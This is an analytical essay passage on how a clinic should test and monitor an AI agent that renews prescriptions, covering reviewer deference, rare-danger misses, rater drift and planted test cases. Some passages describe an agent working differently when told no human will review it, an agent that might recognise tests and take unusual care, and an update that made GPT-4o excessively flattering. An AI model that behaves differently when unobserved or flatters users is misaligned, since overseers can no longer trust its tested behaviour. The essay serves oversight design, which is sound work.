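On the four analytical decisions, they chose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time. If the agent had had no influence, the figure would have been about 50%, whatever their own preferences, because a coin toss decided which option the agent favoured.

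The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the earlier decisions had already shaped the result. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for those decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations correctly, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

Many analysts probably had no opinion before the agent gave its own. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a position on 77% of the decisions. On 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But when analysts had already taken a position and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time.

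Asking the analysts would not have revealed the agent's influence. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The Transmitter describes an older experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students listings with manipulated prices. Both groups' valuations followed the listed prices equally closely, but the students admitted this influence while the estate agents largely denied it. A clinic therefore can't rely on its physicians' own reports to establish that they judge independently.

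The trial has several limits, most of which Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge. It used one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but not the subject. Nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. They also told the agent to take a side, although an agent without that instruction chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so it strongly favored certain options anyway.

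The most important difference from a clinic is that the analysts were choosing between two defensible options. A physician who reads that a patient on apixaban has blood in the urine has only one, and will probably defer less than the analysts did. Physicians are more likely to defer on a borderline request, such as one where a slightly abnormal kidney result might call for a lower dose.

### How deference inflates the agreement rate

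A coin flip determined the agent's preferences in the trial, so they contained no information about which option was better. An organisation that counted approvals would still have recorded 86% agreement with the agent.

Suppose a reviewer adopts the agent's verdict without judging the case on a share *d* of cases, and judges the rest independently. Then

approval rate = *d* + (1 − *d*) × blind agreement

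In the trial, blind agreement would have been 50%, so an approval rate of 86% gives a *d* of 0.72. An agent with 85% blind agreement could reach Legion's threshold of 98% if physicians deferred on about 87% of requests.

The next table applies the same *d* of 0.72 to agents W and Z from the worked example. W misses 100 critical requests and Z misses 40, and neither ever stops a safe one. We assume the physician is always right when judging independently. For absence of complaint, we also assume that physicians later open one in ten of the agent's approvals and defer at the same rate, *d*.

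| Measure | Objections to W | W's score | Objections to Z | Z's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind agreement | 100 | 99.0% | 40 | 99.6% |
| Approval | 28 | 99.7% | 11 | 99.9% |
| Absence of complaint | 3 | 99.97% | 1 | 99.99% |

If the clinic counted approvals as agreement, even W would comfortably pass both of Legion's stages. Other measures also become less accurate if the clinic calculates them from approvals. Physicians would identify about 71 critical requests, the 60 that Z stopped and the 11 they objected to, so Z's sensitivity would appear to be 84% instead of 60%.

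Physicians may still benefit from seeing the agent's verdict. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that helps security analysts sort emails that users have reported as fraudulent. Analysts who worked with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute as a control group, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. Bono works for Microsoft, and part of the efficiency gain came from the agent putting the most suspicious emails first, but the result is still a good reason to show reviewers an accurate agent's verdicts.

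Such help may not benefit every reviewer, though. The Transmitter also describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the software. This is a small group, but a clinic would most want to use the verdicts of readers like these as its standard.

A clinic can show physicians the agent's verdict to improve their decisions and still test the agent, as long as the physicians record their own verdicts first. If the clinic only counts approvals, it can't tell whether physicians follow the agent because it is right or because they defer to it.

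### Why reviewers miss rare dangers

Physicians who never see the agent's verdict may still overlook a danger because dangers are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested the effect on experts at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists, so that only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read in that time showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in one session. They missed 12% of the cancers, while the practice had missed 30% of the same cancers in ordinary work. Seven of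 the 15 cancers that the practice had missed were found by all six radiologists, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

The radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment, so prevalence was not the only difference between the two settings. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, so a lack of effort is an unlikely explanation.

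A stricter threshold for reporting cancer probably doesn't explain the whole difference in missed cancers either. False alarms were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, but that difference could be due to chance. Under the standard model of detection, a change in threshold alone would have led the radiologists to miss about 17% of cancers in the clinic. The rest of the difference could be due to chance, since the samples are small, but the setting may also have mattered, or the radiologists may have stopped searching sooner.

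If the clinic's physicians behaved like these radiologists, they would catch 88 of 100 critical requests in an enriched test and 70 in ordinary work. Their verdicts in the enriched test would be a better guide to which requests are dangerous, but would overstate how careful the physicians normally are, which matters if the clinic compares the agent with them.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one, with a large average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The true effect may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger shifts, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough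 data to include.

Demanding more evidence for a rare event is sensible if both kinds of error are equally bad. Let *p* be the prevalence and *k* the number of times worse a missed stop is than a needless one. To do the least harm, a physician should stop a request if the evidence in it is at least this many times as likely to come from a critical request as from a safe one:

(1 − *p*) / (*p* × *k*)

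If the two errors are equally bad, the ratio is 1 when half the requests are critical and 99 when 1% are. If a missed stop is 100 times as bad as the other error, the ratio at 1% falls to about 1. A physician whose threshold depends only on how often dangers occur will therefore approve some requests that should be stopped, given the harm a missed stop would do. Evans and colleagues think this habit usually serves people well but may not in medical screening.

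*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) challenges the effect. It reports that people who seldom see a target get used to answering quickly, and that many of their misses are slips they notice at once. When participants could correct their previous answer, they caught many of these mistakes. In 2009, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found that people still often missed some rare targets in harder searches, even when they could correct themselves. An undo button on the approval screen is therefore worth having, but it won't help a physician who never noticed the danger.

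An accurate agent makes the remaining dangers even harder for reviewers to find. Agent Y approves 9,710 requests, of which five are critical, so a physician who checks only its approvals would see one dangerous request in about 1,940 instead of one in 100. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that people playing a mobile luggage-screening game found 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of the ultra-rare ones. The players were not trained screeners, and missing an item in a game harms nobody. But *When experience does not promote expertise* found that security professionals also failed to detect rare fake identity documents.

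### When a category widens

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In 2018, David Levari and colleagues showed people a long series of dots ranging from very purple to very blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began calling some dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The same happened when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rarer. Levari and colleagues called this prevalence-induced concept change, and it persisted even when they warned people about it or paid them to be consistent.

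In a clinic, physicians who see fewer dangerous requests might start to treat milder problems as dangerous. If they stopped 1% of the safe requests (99 of them) as well as all 100 critical ones, Agent Z's agreement with them would fall from 99.6% to 98.6%, even though Z had not changed.

When a target becomes rare, people may grow more reluctant to report it or widen their idea of what counts as one, and which they do seems to depend largely on feedback. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), people searched for a letter T among Ls. One group was told after each answer whether it was right, and missed more targets as targets became rarer. A second group got no feedback and did not miss reliably more, but raised more false alarms. People with feedback can be sure that targets are rare, whereas people without it may suspect they are overlooking some.

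Studies of medical images found a similar but weaker effect. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, an online study of skin lesions, people who had feedback became more conservative when the lesions they were looking for were rare. People without feedback shifted slightly the other way, but that could have been chance. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* tested experts and novices who looked for cancerous blood cells. According to Caruso and colleagues' summary, feedback made both groups more conservative when these cells were rare, and neither group's threshold changed significantly without it.

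These experiments don't show which way the standards of the clinic's physicians would shift. The physicians seldom learn whether an approval was right, which suggests a small shift or a wider category. But they know from experience that most renewals are safe, and the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study missed more cancers in ordinary work, without feedback on each answer. The skin-lesion study also found that people who had just worked with rare targets and feedback remained more conservative afterwards, so a physician may carry the standard from one queue into the next.

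Giving physicians the right answer after every request would not solve the problem, because it would tend to make them more conservative. It is also rarely possible. *When experience does not promote expertise* notes that identity checks would not need a human screener if the correct answer were already known.

### Rater drift

A reviewer's standard can also change while the cases stay the same, which researchers call rater drift. Much of the early evidence comes from psychologists who trained people to record behaviour with a fixed set of codes. In 1970, John Reid reported that such observers were much more reliable when they knew someone was checking their work than when they thought nobody was. Paul Taplin and Reid found in 1973 that reliability fell once training ended, but held up better among observers who expected random checks.

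Physicians are most aware of being checked during an agent's trial period. In Utah, regulators, the company and the medical board were interested in the first few hundred verdicts. Physicians who review a monthly sample a year later may be less careful.

Behavioural researchers in the 1970s noticed that two observers who regularly compared notes could develop their own interpretation of the codes. They continued to agree with each other while moving away from the written definitions and from other pairs, so high agreement within a pair didn't show that either person still applied the original standard.

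Research on exam marking suggests that reviewers' standards need not all drift in the same direction. In 2011, George Leckie and Jo-Anne Baird reported on the marking of a 2008 national writing test for 14-year-olds in England. They found that markers as a group had not become significantly stricter or more lenient, but that individual markers' severity was unstable over time. Such changes may largely cancel out among hundreds of markers, but a clinic with three physicians can't count on that.

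An agent and a physician can drift together in the same way as two observers. Suppose in January the clinic's physician stops all 100 critical requests and agent Z stops 60. The physician sees Z's verdicts every day, and Z is usually right. By June, the physician has come to accept the kinds of warning sign in the other 40 and stops only the 60 requests that Z stops.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
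| Critical requests the physician stops | 100 | 60 |
| Critical requests Z stops | 60 | 60 |
| Percent agreement | 99.6% | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.75 | 1 |
| Z's apparent sensitivity | 60% | 100% |
| Critical requests that both approve | 0 | 40 |

In January the physician would have caught the 40 dangerous requests that Z missed, but in June nobody catches them, even though Z has improved by every measure the clinic has. The same result could arise if a developer retrained a more careful agent on the decisions of a physician who had become lenient.

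The drift would also count against a better agent. Y agreed with the physician on 98.0% of requests in January. If the physician's 60 stops in June are all among the requests that Y stops, their agreement falls to 97.7%, because the clinic now counts 35 of Y's correct stops as needless. To notice the problem, the clinic would need to compare both Y and the physician with a fixed standard, such as old cases with settled verdicts.

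### Changes in the agent and its work

The agent may also change, often for reasons outside the clinic's control. Most organisations rent their models from an AI company, which replaces or adjusts them several times a year. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI later said its usual pre-release tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. An agreement rate measured before such an update was measured on a different agent from the one now in use.

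Reviewers may not notice a change of model. In *Project Deal*, people whose agents ran on a weaker model did not notice that they were getting worse deals. The 50-analyst trial also raises the concern that, if an agent has strong preferences, a new model may have different ones, and reviewers who tend to defer would follow them. The clinic's prescribing could then change while the approval rate stayed the same.

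The agent's instructions and tasks can change too. *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Code did the same programming tasks with three descriptions. The first included only the task, the second also included a statement that the code would become training data for a new model, and the third included both of these and a statement that no human would review the output.

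One task was to speed up programs that run on graphics chips. As the descriptions grew longer, the cost of a session rose by between 42% and 62%, and program quality fell by 25% in the initial runs. In a larger rerun, the drop in quality was smaller and statistically inconclusive. On a second task, fixing a bug in a program that trains a small language model, the agent took 19% more turns but found the same fix every time.

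This is weak evidence that quality suffered, though the extra work was fairly consistent. It still matters for an autonomy gate, because human review ends when an agent passes. An agent that can tell whether a physician will check its decisions may behave differently once review ends, and a clinic can't detect this from decisions the agent made under review.

The clinic might also make more ordinary changes, such as adding drugs to the agent's list, connecting another laboratory's records or starting to serve older patients. Each can introduce kinds of critical requests that were rare or absent when physicians measured the agreement rate.

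### Losing the expert's verdict

As long as physicians review every request, the clinic can fill in all four cells of the two-by-two table. Once agent Y acts alone, physicians see only the 290 requests that it stops. They can determine that 95 of those were critical and 195 were safe. But they don't judge the 9,710 requests that Y approves, so the clinic can no longer calculate percent agreement, kappa or sensitivity.

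Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective-labels problem in 2017. Their main example was bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would have missed trial only if the judge releases that person. In a clinic, the agent's own decisions determine which requests an expert judges, so no expert judges the requests where the agent should have stopped but didn't.

The remaining figures are hard to interpret because a fall in escalations could mean that fewer critical requests arrived or that Y missed more of them. Suppose Y deteriorated and caught only 50 of the 100 critical requests. Physicians would see 50 justified stops instead of 95. They would see the same number if Y still caught 95% of critical requests and only about 53 had arrived.

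The figures would also make the wrong agents look good. Physicians would uphold all 60 of Z's stops but only a third of Y's, even though Z misses 40 critical requests and Y misses five. W would draw no criticism because it never sends the physicians anything.

This can make an agent less careful over time. Physicians complain about needless stops because they have to deal with them, but they give no verdicts on missed stops. If a developer retrains the agent on the physicians' verdicts, each round is likely to push it towards approving more.

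The clinic will discover some missed stops when a patient is harmed. But a harmed patient may go to a hospital that never tells the clinic, or might have had the same bleed even on a lower dose. The clinic would again be relying on the absence of complaints.

Utah has planned for part of this problem by having physicians in the Doctronic pilot keep checking a monthly sample of renewals. But if the clinic's physicians checked a random 10% of Y's 9,710 approvals, there would be a 59% chance that they saw none of its five missed stops.

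## A gate that measures severe errors directly

Random audits catch so few missed stops that a clinic has to test an agent on many requests already known to be dangerous, both before and after the agent starts acting alone. A gate that does this could have seven steps.

1. Choose one class of actions, such as renewing blood-pressure tablets for 30 days, and list the errors in that class that would do serious harm.
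2. Before any testing, fix the error rates the clinic will tolerate and how many needless stops are as bad as one missed stop.
3. Collect a random sample of ordinary requests and an enriched sample with many known critical ones.
4. Have at least two physicians judge every case without seeing the agent's verdict or each other's. A panel then settles every case on which any of the verdicts differ, plus a random share of those on which they all agree.
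5. Report sensitivity and specificity with confidence bounds, next to the same figures for the clinic's current process.
6. If the agent passes, let it act alone on this class only, starting with actions that staff can reverse.
7. Keep testing it, and state in advance what will end its autonomy.

### Definitions and limits

The list of critical errors comes first because sensitivity depends on what counts as critical. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a test of IDx-DR, an AI system that screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. Its sensitivity was 91% when specialists graded the photographs by one set of criteria and 68% when they used another. A company that could choose the criteria after seeing the results would have a reason to choose the set that gave 91%.

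A clinic can build its list from incident reports, drug warnings and past cases in which a physician caught a problem late. The list should include omissions, such as failing to ask a patient on apixaban about bleeding, because most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in AI medical advice were omissions.

Suppose the clinic requires an agent to stop at least 90% of critical requests and let through at least 95% of safe ones, with both rates established at 95% confidence. The agent must also miss fewer critical requests than the physicians do now, and its expected loss must be lower than with no autonomy, counting each missed stop as 100 needless stops.

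### The four agents under the new gate

The clinic and its neighbours find 200 critical requests in their records, about as many as 20,000 ordinary requests would contain. They add a random sample of 1,000 requests, of which 990 are safe. An agent can miss at most 12 of the 200 critical requests and still show that its true sensitivity is at least 90%. The table assumes that each agent performs exactly at its average.

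| Agent | Critical requests stopped, out of 200 | Lower bound on sensitivity | Safe requests stopped, out of 990 | New gate | Percent agreement in random sample | Gate at 98.5% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 0% | 0 | Fails | 99.0% | Passes |
| X | 40 | 15% | 2 | Fails | 99.0% | Passes |
| Y | 190 | 92% | 20 | Passes | 98.0% | Fails |
| Z | 120 | 54% | 0 | Fails | 99.6% | Passes |

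The new gate reverses all four decisions, but an agent as good as Y would still miss more than 12 of the 200 critical cases about one time in five. Testing on more critical cases would make that less likely.

Y must also do better than the physicians. The clinic should measure the physicians' sensitivity by slipping known critical requests into their ordinary queue, because radiologists in a study by Evans and colleagues missed far more cancers in ordinary work than in a test session. If the physicians stop 80% of these requests, Y's 95% is a clear improvement.

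Percent agreement is still useful as a cheap first check. If physicians agree with one another on 97% of requests and an agent agrees with them on only 70%, the agent may be reading the wrong field in the record, and the clinic should find out before paying for a full test. A sudden fall from 98% to 90% is a similar warning. But low agreement is only a reason to investigate, since the agent may be right, as Anthropic's automated reviewer was when it blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers had approved.

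### Granting and withdrawing autonomy

Even a good test leaves some doubt, so it makes sense to grant autonomy first where mistakes are easiest to reverse. If the pharmacy waits a day before dispensing, a physician can cancel a mistaken renewal before the patient takes the drug, but not after. In software, engineers can often undo a change to a web page within minutes but may never recover a deleted database. Each class of actions added later needs its own list of critical errors and its own test.

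Once Y acts alone, the clinic can plant 20 known critical requests in its queue each month, using invented patients and making sure that the pharmacy never dispenses the drugs. Suppose Y loses its autonomy if it approves four or more of the 20 in a month. While Y's sensitivity stays at 95%, this will happen in 1.6% of months, which means at least once in about one year out of six. If its sensitivity falls to 50%, the clinic will almost certainly notice in the first month. If it falls to 80%, the clinic has a 59% chance of noticing in the first month and a 93% chance within three.

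Physicians should also review a random sample of real approvals. This sample is too small to measure sensitivity, but it may contain kinds of danger that nobody thought to plant. Every few months, the physicians and the agent should also rejudge a fixed set of old cases mixed into their ordinary work. The correct verdicts on these cases are already settled, so the clinic can see whether the physicians' or the agent's standards have drifted.

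If an approval seriously harms a patient, the clinic should withdraw the agent's autonomy on that class without waiting for statistics, and should not restore it before learning why the harm happened. The agent should also have to pass the test again when it gets a new version of its underlying model, starts to handle new drugs, or starts to read a new source of records. The clinic has to keep enough physicians to take over the work, or it won't be able to withdraw autonomy when it should.

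### The first autonomous diagnostic system

A 2017 clinical trial of IDx-DR followed much of this procedure. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested whether the system could detect diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage that can cause blindness) from photographs without a doctor looking at them. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. IDx, which makes the system, paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software and denied the company access to it until the data were final.

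The researchers had agreed the targets with the FDA in advance. They aimed for a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5%, and the trial would succeed only if it ruled out values below 75% and 77.5%, respectively. Midway through, they began recruiting patients with high blood sugar to find more people with the disease, and they corrected the specificity for this change.

The reference standard was the majority verdict of three trained readers rather than ordinary clinical opinion. Specialist photographers took wider and more detailed images than the AI system received, and the readers graded them without seeing the system's output.

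Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the system detected 173 of them. After the planned statistical adjustments, sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). The trial therefore showed that sensitivity was above 75%, but not that it was above the 85% target. The system did better on patients whose disease threatened their sight, detecting 37 of 38.

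Percent agreement with the readers was 89%, but this figure would have been much less useful to the FDA, because a system that declared every patient healthy would have scored 76%. Agreement with ordinary ophthalmologists would have been an even worse test. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists detected only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard, so many of the system's correct detections would have counted as false alarms.

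The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 as the first autonomous AI diagnostic system in any field of medicine. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer accepts contractual liability for the system, which gives it a financial reason to act if accuracy falls.

*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a newer system, AEYE-DS, against higher preset goals of 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity. In the first study, it reached 93% sensitivity and 91% specificity, and both confidence intervals lay entirely above the goals. Several of the paper's authors work for the company that makes AEYE-DS.

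Results after approval have been more mixed. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports on the system's use in 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital, without the eye drops that widen the pupil. When the system gave a result, its grade exactly matched the ophthalmologist's in only 54.2% of patients, and kappa was 0.28. It would have failed an agreement test badly, but most of the mismatches were in the safe direction. It rated the disease as worse than the ophthalmologist did in 41.0% of patients and as milder in only 4.8%, and its sensitivity to severe disease was 94.4%.

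That last figure leaves out more than a third of the patients, for whom staff couldn't take a usable photograph or the system couldn't grade it. These were often the patients who most needed an examination. Staff failed to get a full set of images for 37% of those with severe disease in the left eye, compared with 10.5% of all patients. Chen and Chen (2026), in *From validation to public health impact*, warn that excluding such patients can make a screening programme look safer than it is. A gate should report how often the agent gives no answer and require a human to take those cases. Chen and Chen also call for developers to record which version is in use, retest the system after each update, and monitor it after release.

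### Standards for scoring essays

Testing companies have used software to score students' writing for many years, and they do rely heavily on agreement with humans. The usual standards come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012). As Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, summarise them, there are three thresholds:

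- The quadratic weighted kappa between software and humans, which penalises large differences in score much more than small ones, should be at least 0.70.
- It should be less than 0.10 below the kappa between two humans.
- The average scores from software and humans should differ by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

The 0.70 threshold is less arbitrary than Landis and Koch's bands, because a correlation of 0.70 means the software accounts for about half of the variation in human scores (0.70² = 0.49). But Williamson and colleagues treated agreement as only one of five kinds of evidence. The other four concern whether the software suits the test's purpose, whether its scores relate to independent measures of ability, whether it works on other questions, and how it affects different groups of students.

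Casabianca and colleagues found a test question on which the software easily met the kappa and average-score standards, with a kappa of 0.86 and almost no difference in average scores, yet did poorly on another measure. That measure compares the software's scores with the "true" score, the average that a response would get from many human raters:

proportional reduction in error = 1 − (mean squared error in predicting true scores / variance of true scores)

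A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that gives every response the average true score gets 0. The software scored 0.25. This measure removes random differences between raters, but an error most raters make is still part of the "true" score.

Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* shows how the standards work in practice. Software scored about 9.7 million written responses, and humans rescored about 28% of them. About 10% of all responses went to humans at random, and those scorers did not see the software's score. Others went to humans because the software had low confidence or the response was unusual. When a human rescored a response, the human score counted. Staff reviewed the results every day. The software agreed less with humans on the low-confidence responses, so the confidence measure was identifying the difficult ones.

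A clinic needs this kind of blind, random and continuous review. The agreement thresholds are harder to transfer, because an unnecessary delay for one patient doesn't offset a missed bleed in another. A student's final score combines many questions, so a point too many on one may offset a point too few on another.

### Judging autonomy by its outcomes

Driverless cars can be judged by counting their crashes, so no expert has to decide whether a car braked when a human would have. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its crash rate with that of human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. That rate is 82% lower and amounts to about 841 fewer crashes. The cars were in about three crashes with serious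 injuries or deaths, 95% fewer than the 58 or so expected at the human rate.

Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that the federal government requires, and it published the data. The human rate for injury crashes is adjusted upward because people don't report about 32% of these crashes to the police, and the right size for that adjustment is uncertain. Without it, the reduction would still be about 74%. The comparison doesn't show that Waymo's cars are safer than a careful driver, because the human average includes people who are drunk or distracted. It also doesn't show that the cars are safe everywhere, since the human benchmark excludes freeways and neither dataset includes much driving in snow.

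Outcomes are the best evidence where they are clear and someone reliably records them, but they arrive only after the system has started to act alone. Human drivers in these areas have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so by the rule of three a driverless fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it was safer. Waymo accordingly says that it does not use its crash comparison to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. It decides that beforehand with a safety case, a structured argument backed by test results.

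A clinic is in a weaker position than Waymo because it often can't trace harm back to a renewal. It should still follow up hospital admissions and deaths among its patients, but this follow-up can't replace planted cases.

### Acting only when confident

With selective autonomy, an agent acts alone only when its confidence is above a threshold and hands every other request in its class to a person, as the Texas software does. If agent Z is less confident about the 40 dangerous requests it approves than about most safe ones, a stricter threshold would send many of those 40 to a person, along with some safe requests. A threshold wouldn't help with agent W if W is equally confident about every request, because W would then act alone on all of them or none.

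The difficulty is choosing the threshold. An agent that reports 95% confidence may be right much less often than that. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a method that doesn't require the confidence scores to be accurate. It uses a set of *n* calibration cases with known answers and chooses the least cautious threshold at which

(*n* / (*n* + 1)) × average loss + *B* / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

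The loss measures how bad a case's result is, *B* is the largest possible loss, and α is the limit on the average loss. The term with *B* accounts for the worst possible result on the next case.

Suppose the clinic calibrates an agent on 200 critical requests, counts each missed stop as a loss of 1, and sets α at 5%. The rule becomes

(missed stops + 1) / 201 ≤ 0.05

so the clinic can lower the threshold until the agent would miss nine of the 200. The guarantee is that the chance of missing the next critical request is at most 5%.

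This guarantee is an average over the calibration sets that the clinic might have drawn. In about 45% of them, a threshold that allows nine misses would have a true miss rate above 5%. To be 95% confident that its own threshold keeps the true miss rate to 5% or less, the clinic could allow only four misses. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues used software to mark growths in images of the gut and set a limit of 10% on the share of each growth that it missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the missed share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points between splits.

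The method also makes two assumptions. The first is that calibration cases and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This fails if the clinic calibrates on obvious dangers and later meets subtle ones. The second is that more caution never increases the loss. This holds if the loss counts missed stops, but not if it counts total harm, because needless stops can injure patients too. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without the second assumption, the loss can exceed the limit by almost any amount.

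Two later papers extend the method. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) controls the average loss in the worst cases instead of in all cases, which suits a clinic worried about deaths. It still needs the same two assumptions. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adjusts how an agent chooses its actions when no simple threshold on the loss exists.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, apply a related idea to AI judges that choose the better of two answers. They guarantee that when a judge is confident enough to give a verdict, it will agree with the majority of human annotators at least as often as the user requires. They start with the strictest confidence threshold, calculate an upper confidence bound on the rate of disagreement above it, and lower the threshold step by step, stopping just before the bound exceeds the rate the user allows. Unlike the average guarantee of conformal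 risk control, theirs holds for the calibration set actually used, with a probability that the user chooses.

The method measures confidence by having the model imitate several human annotators and checking how much the imitations agree. This worked better than using the model's own probabilities. On one benchmark, the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its actual agreement with humans fell from about 22 percentage points to just under 10. A cheap model judges first and passes the cases it isn't confident about to a stronger one.

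The system was calibrated on 500 cases from a set of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement. It gave a verdict on 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 trials. Relying on GPT-4's own confidence alone produced verdicts on 89.6% of cases but met the target in only 42.0% of trials. These models are old, but the guarantee holds whichever model the user chooses.

It is still a guarantee of agreement, so it has the weaknesses described in earlier sections. Suppose the clinic calibrates agent W on 500 requests, five of them critical, and W has the same high confidence in every approval. W disagrees with the physicians on five requests, so the 90% upper bound on its disagreement rate is about 1.8%. With a target of 98% agreement, the method would certify W to act on every request. If the physicians all overlook the same kidney problem, each dangerous approval that results also counts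 as agreement. A clinic can avoid both problems by calibrating on critical cases whose verdicts a panel has settled and by limiting missed stops instead of disagreements.

### Objections to the gate

Two physicians who each spend five minutes on 1,200 cases will need 200 hours in total, and the panel will need more. That is a lot for one clinic, but Y would save about 800 hours of review on every 10,000 requests, and clinics that use the same agent can share a test. The eye-disease trial was similar in size, with 149 patients with the disease and 682 without it planned. Continuous checking need not cancel the savings. Texas hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023, and The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that it would need fewer than 2,000 in 2024, even with humans rescoring a quarter of the responses. For actions that can't do serious harm, a much simpler gate is enough.

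Planted cases may be easier than real ones. A nearly identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images, about ten percentage points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the laboratory's reference standard, which experts set using only the images the software saw. Even when planted cases come from real records, clinics should therefore decide the correct answers using more information than the agent receives, and report results separately for obvious and subtle dangers. The results may still overstate how well the agent detects real dangers. Planted cases are more reliable for detecting a decline in the agent's performance, because any bias in a stable set of cases affects every month's results in the same way.

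A capable agent might recognise a test, for example by noticing that a patient has no past appointments, and take unusual care. Staff can make this harder by giving planted patients full histories, sending their requests through the live system, and never telling the agent that it is under review. They can also compare how often the agent stops similar requests in the test and in ordinary work. If it stops 5% of ordinary apixaban renewals in the test and 2% in practice, staff should find out why. These measures can't rule out that an agent reliably distinguishes the test from ordinary work, which is a reason to keep reviewing real approvals and to limit what the agent can do even when it passes.

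A list of severe errors can leave some out. The system in the eye-disease trial was tested for one disease, and finding glaucoma was not its job. Eleven patients had a sign of possible glaucoma, and the system flagged only five of them. An eye doctor might have noticed the other six. Physicians who audit random approvals should ask whether anything about the case is dangerous, not just whether it fits the list. If they check 1,000 approvals and find no unlisted danger, there could still be one in about 30 of every 10,000 approvals. For harms rarer than that, the clinic has to depend on reversible actions, small first steps and quick reporting.

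While the clinic tests an agent that is better than its physicians, patients go on suffering the physicians' mistakes. If the physicians stop 80 of every 100 critical requests and Y stops 95, the physicians will miss 15 more than Y would in every 10,000 requests, of which 100 are critical. Such delays can do serious harm. Waymo's figures suggest that refusing for years to let its cars drive alone would have meant hundreds more injury crashes.

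The clinic can avoid most of the harm by first letting Y stop requests, and only later letting it approve them on its own. During the test, a request goes ahead only if both Y and a physician approve it. Patients benefit from Y's caution immediately, and the clinic gives up only the time its physicians would have saved. This works less well where the danger is a shortage of experts. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should, so for many of them the alternative to IDx-DR was no examination.

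The argument from delay does count against a limit that the present process couldn't meet. If physicians stop 80% of critical requests, a requirement of 90% would exclude an agent that stops 88%, and patients would be worse off. The FDA would have made the same mistake if it had demanded 90% sensitivity from a system that found 87% of cases, when ophthalmologists had found 33% to 73%. A clinic in that position should lower its limit before the test to a level still clearly better than its physicians achieve, and raise it as better agents become available.
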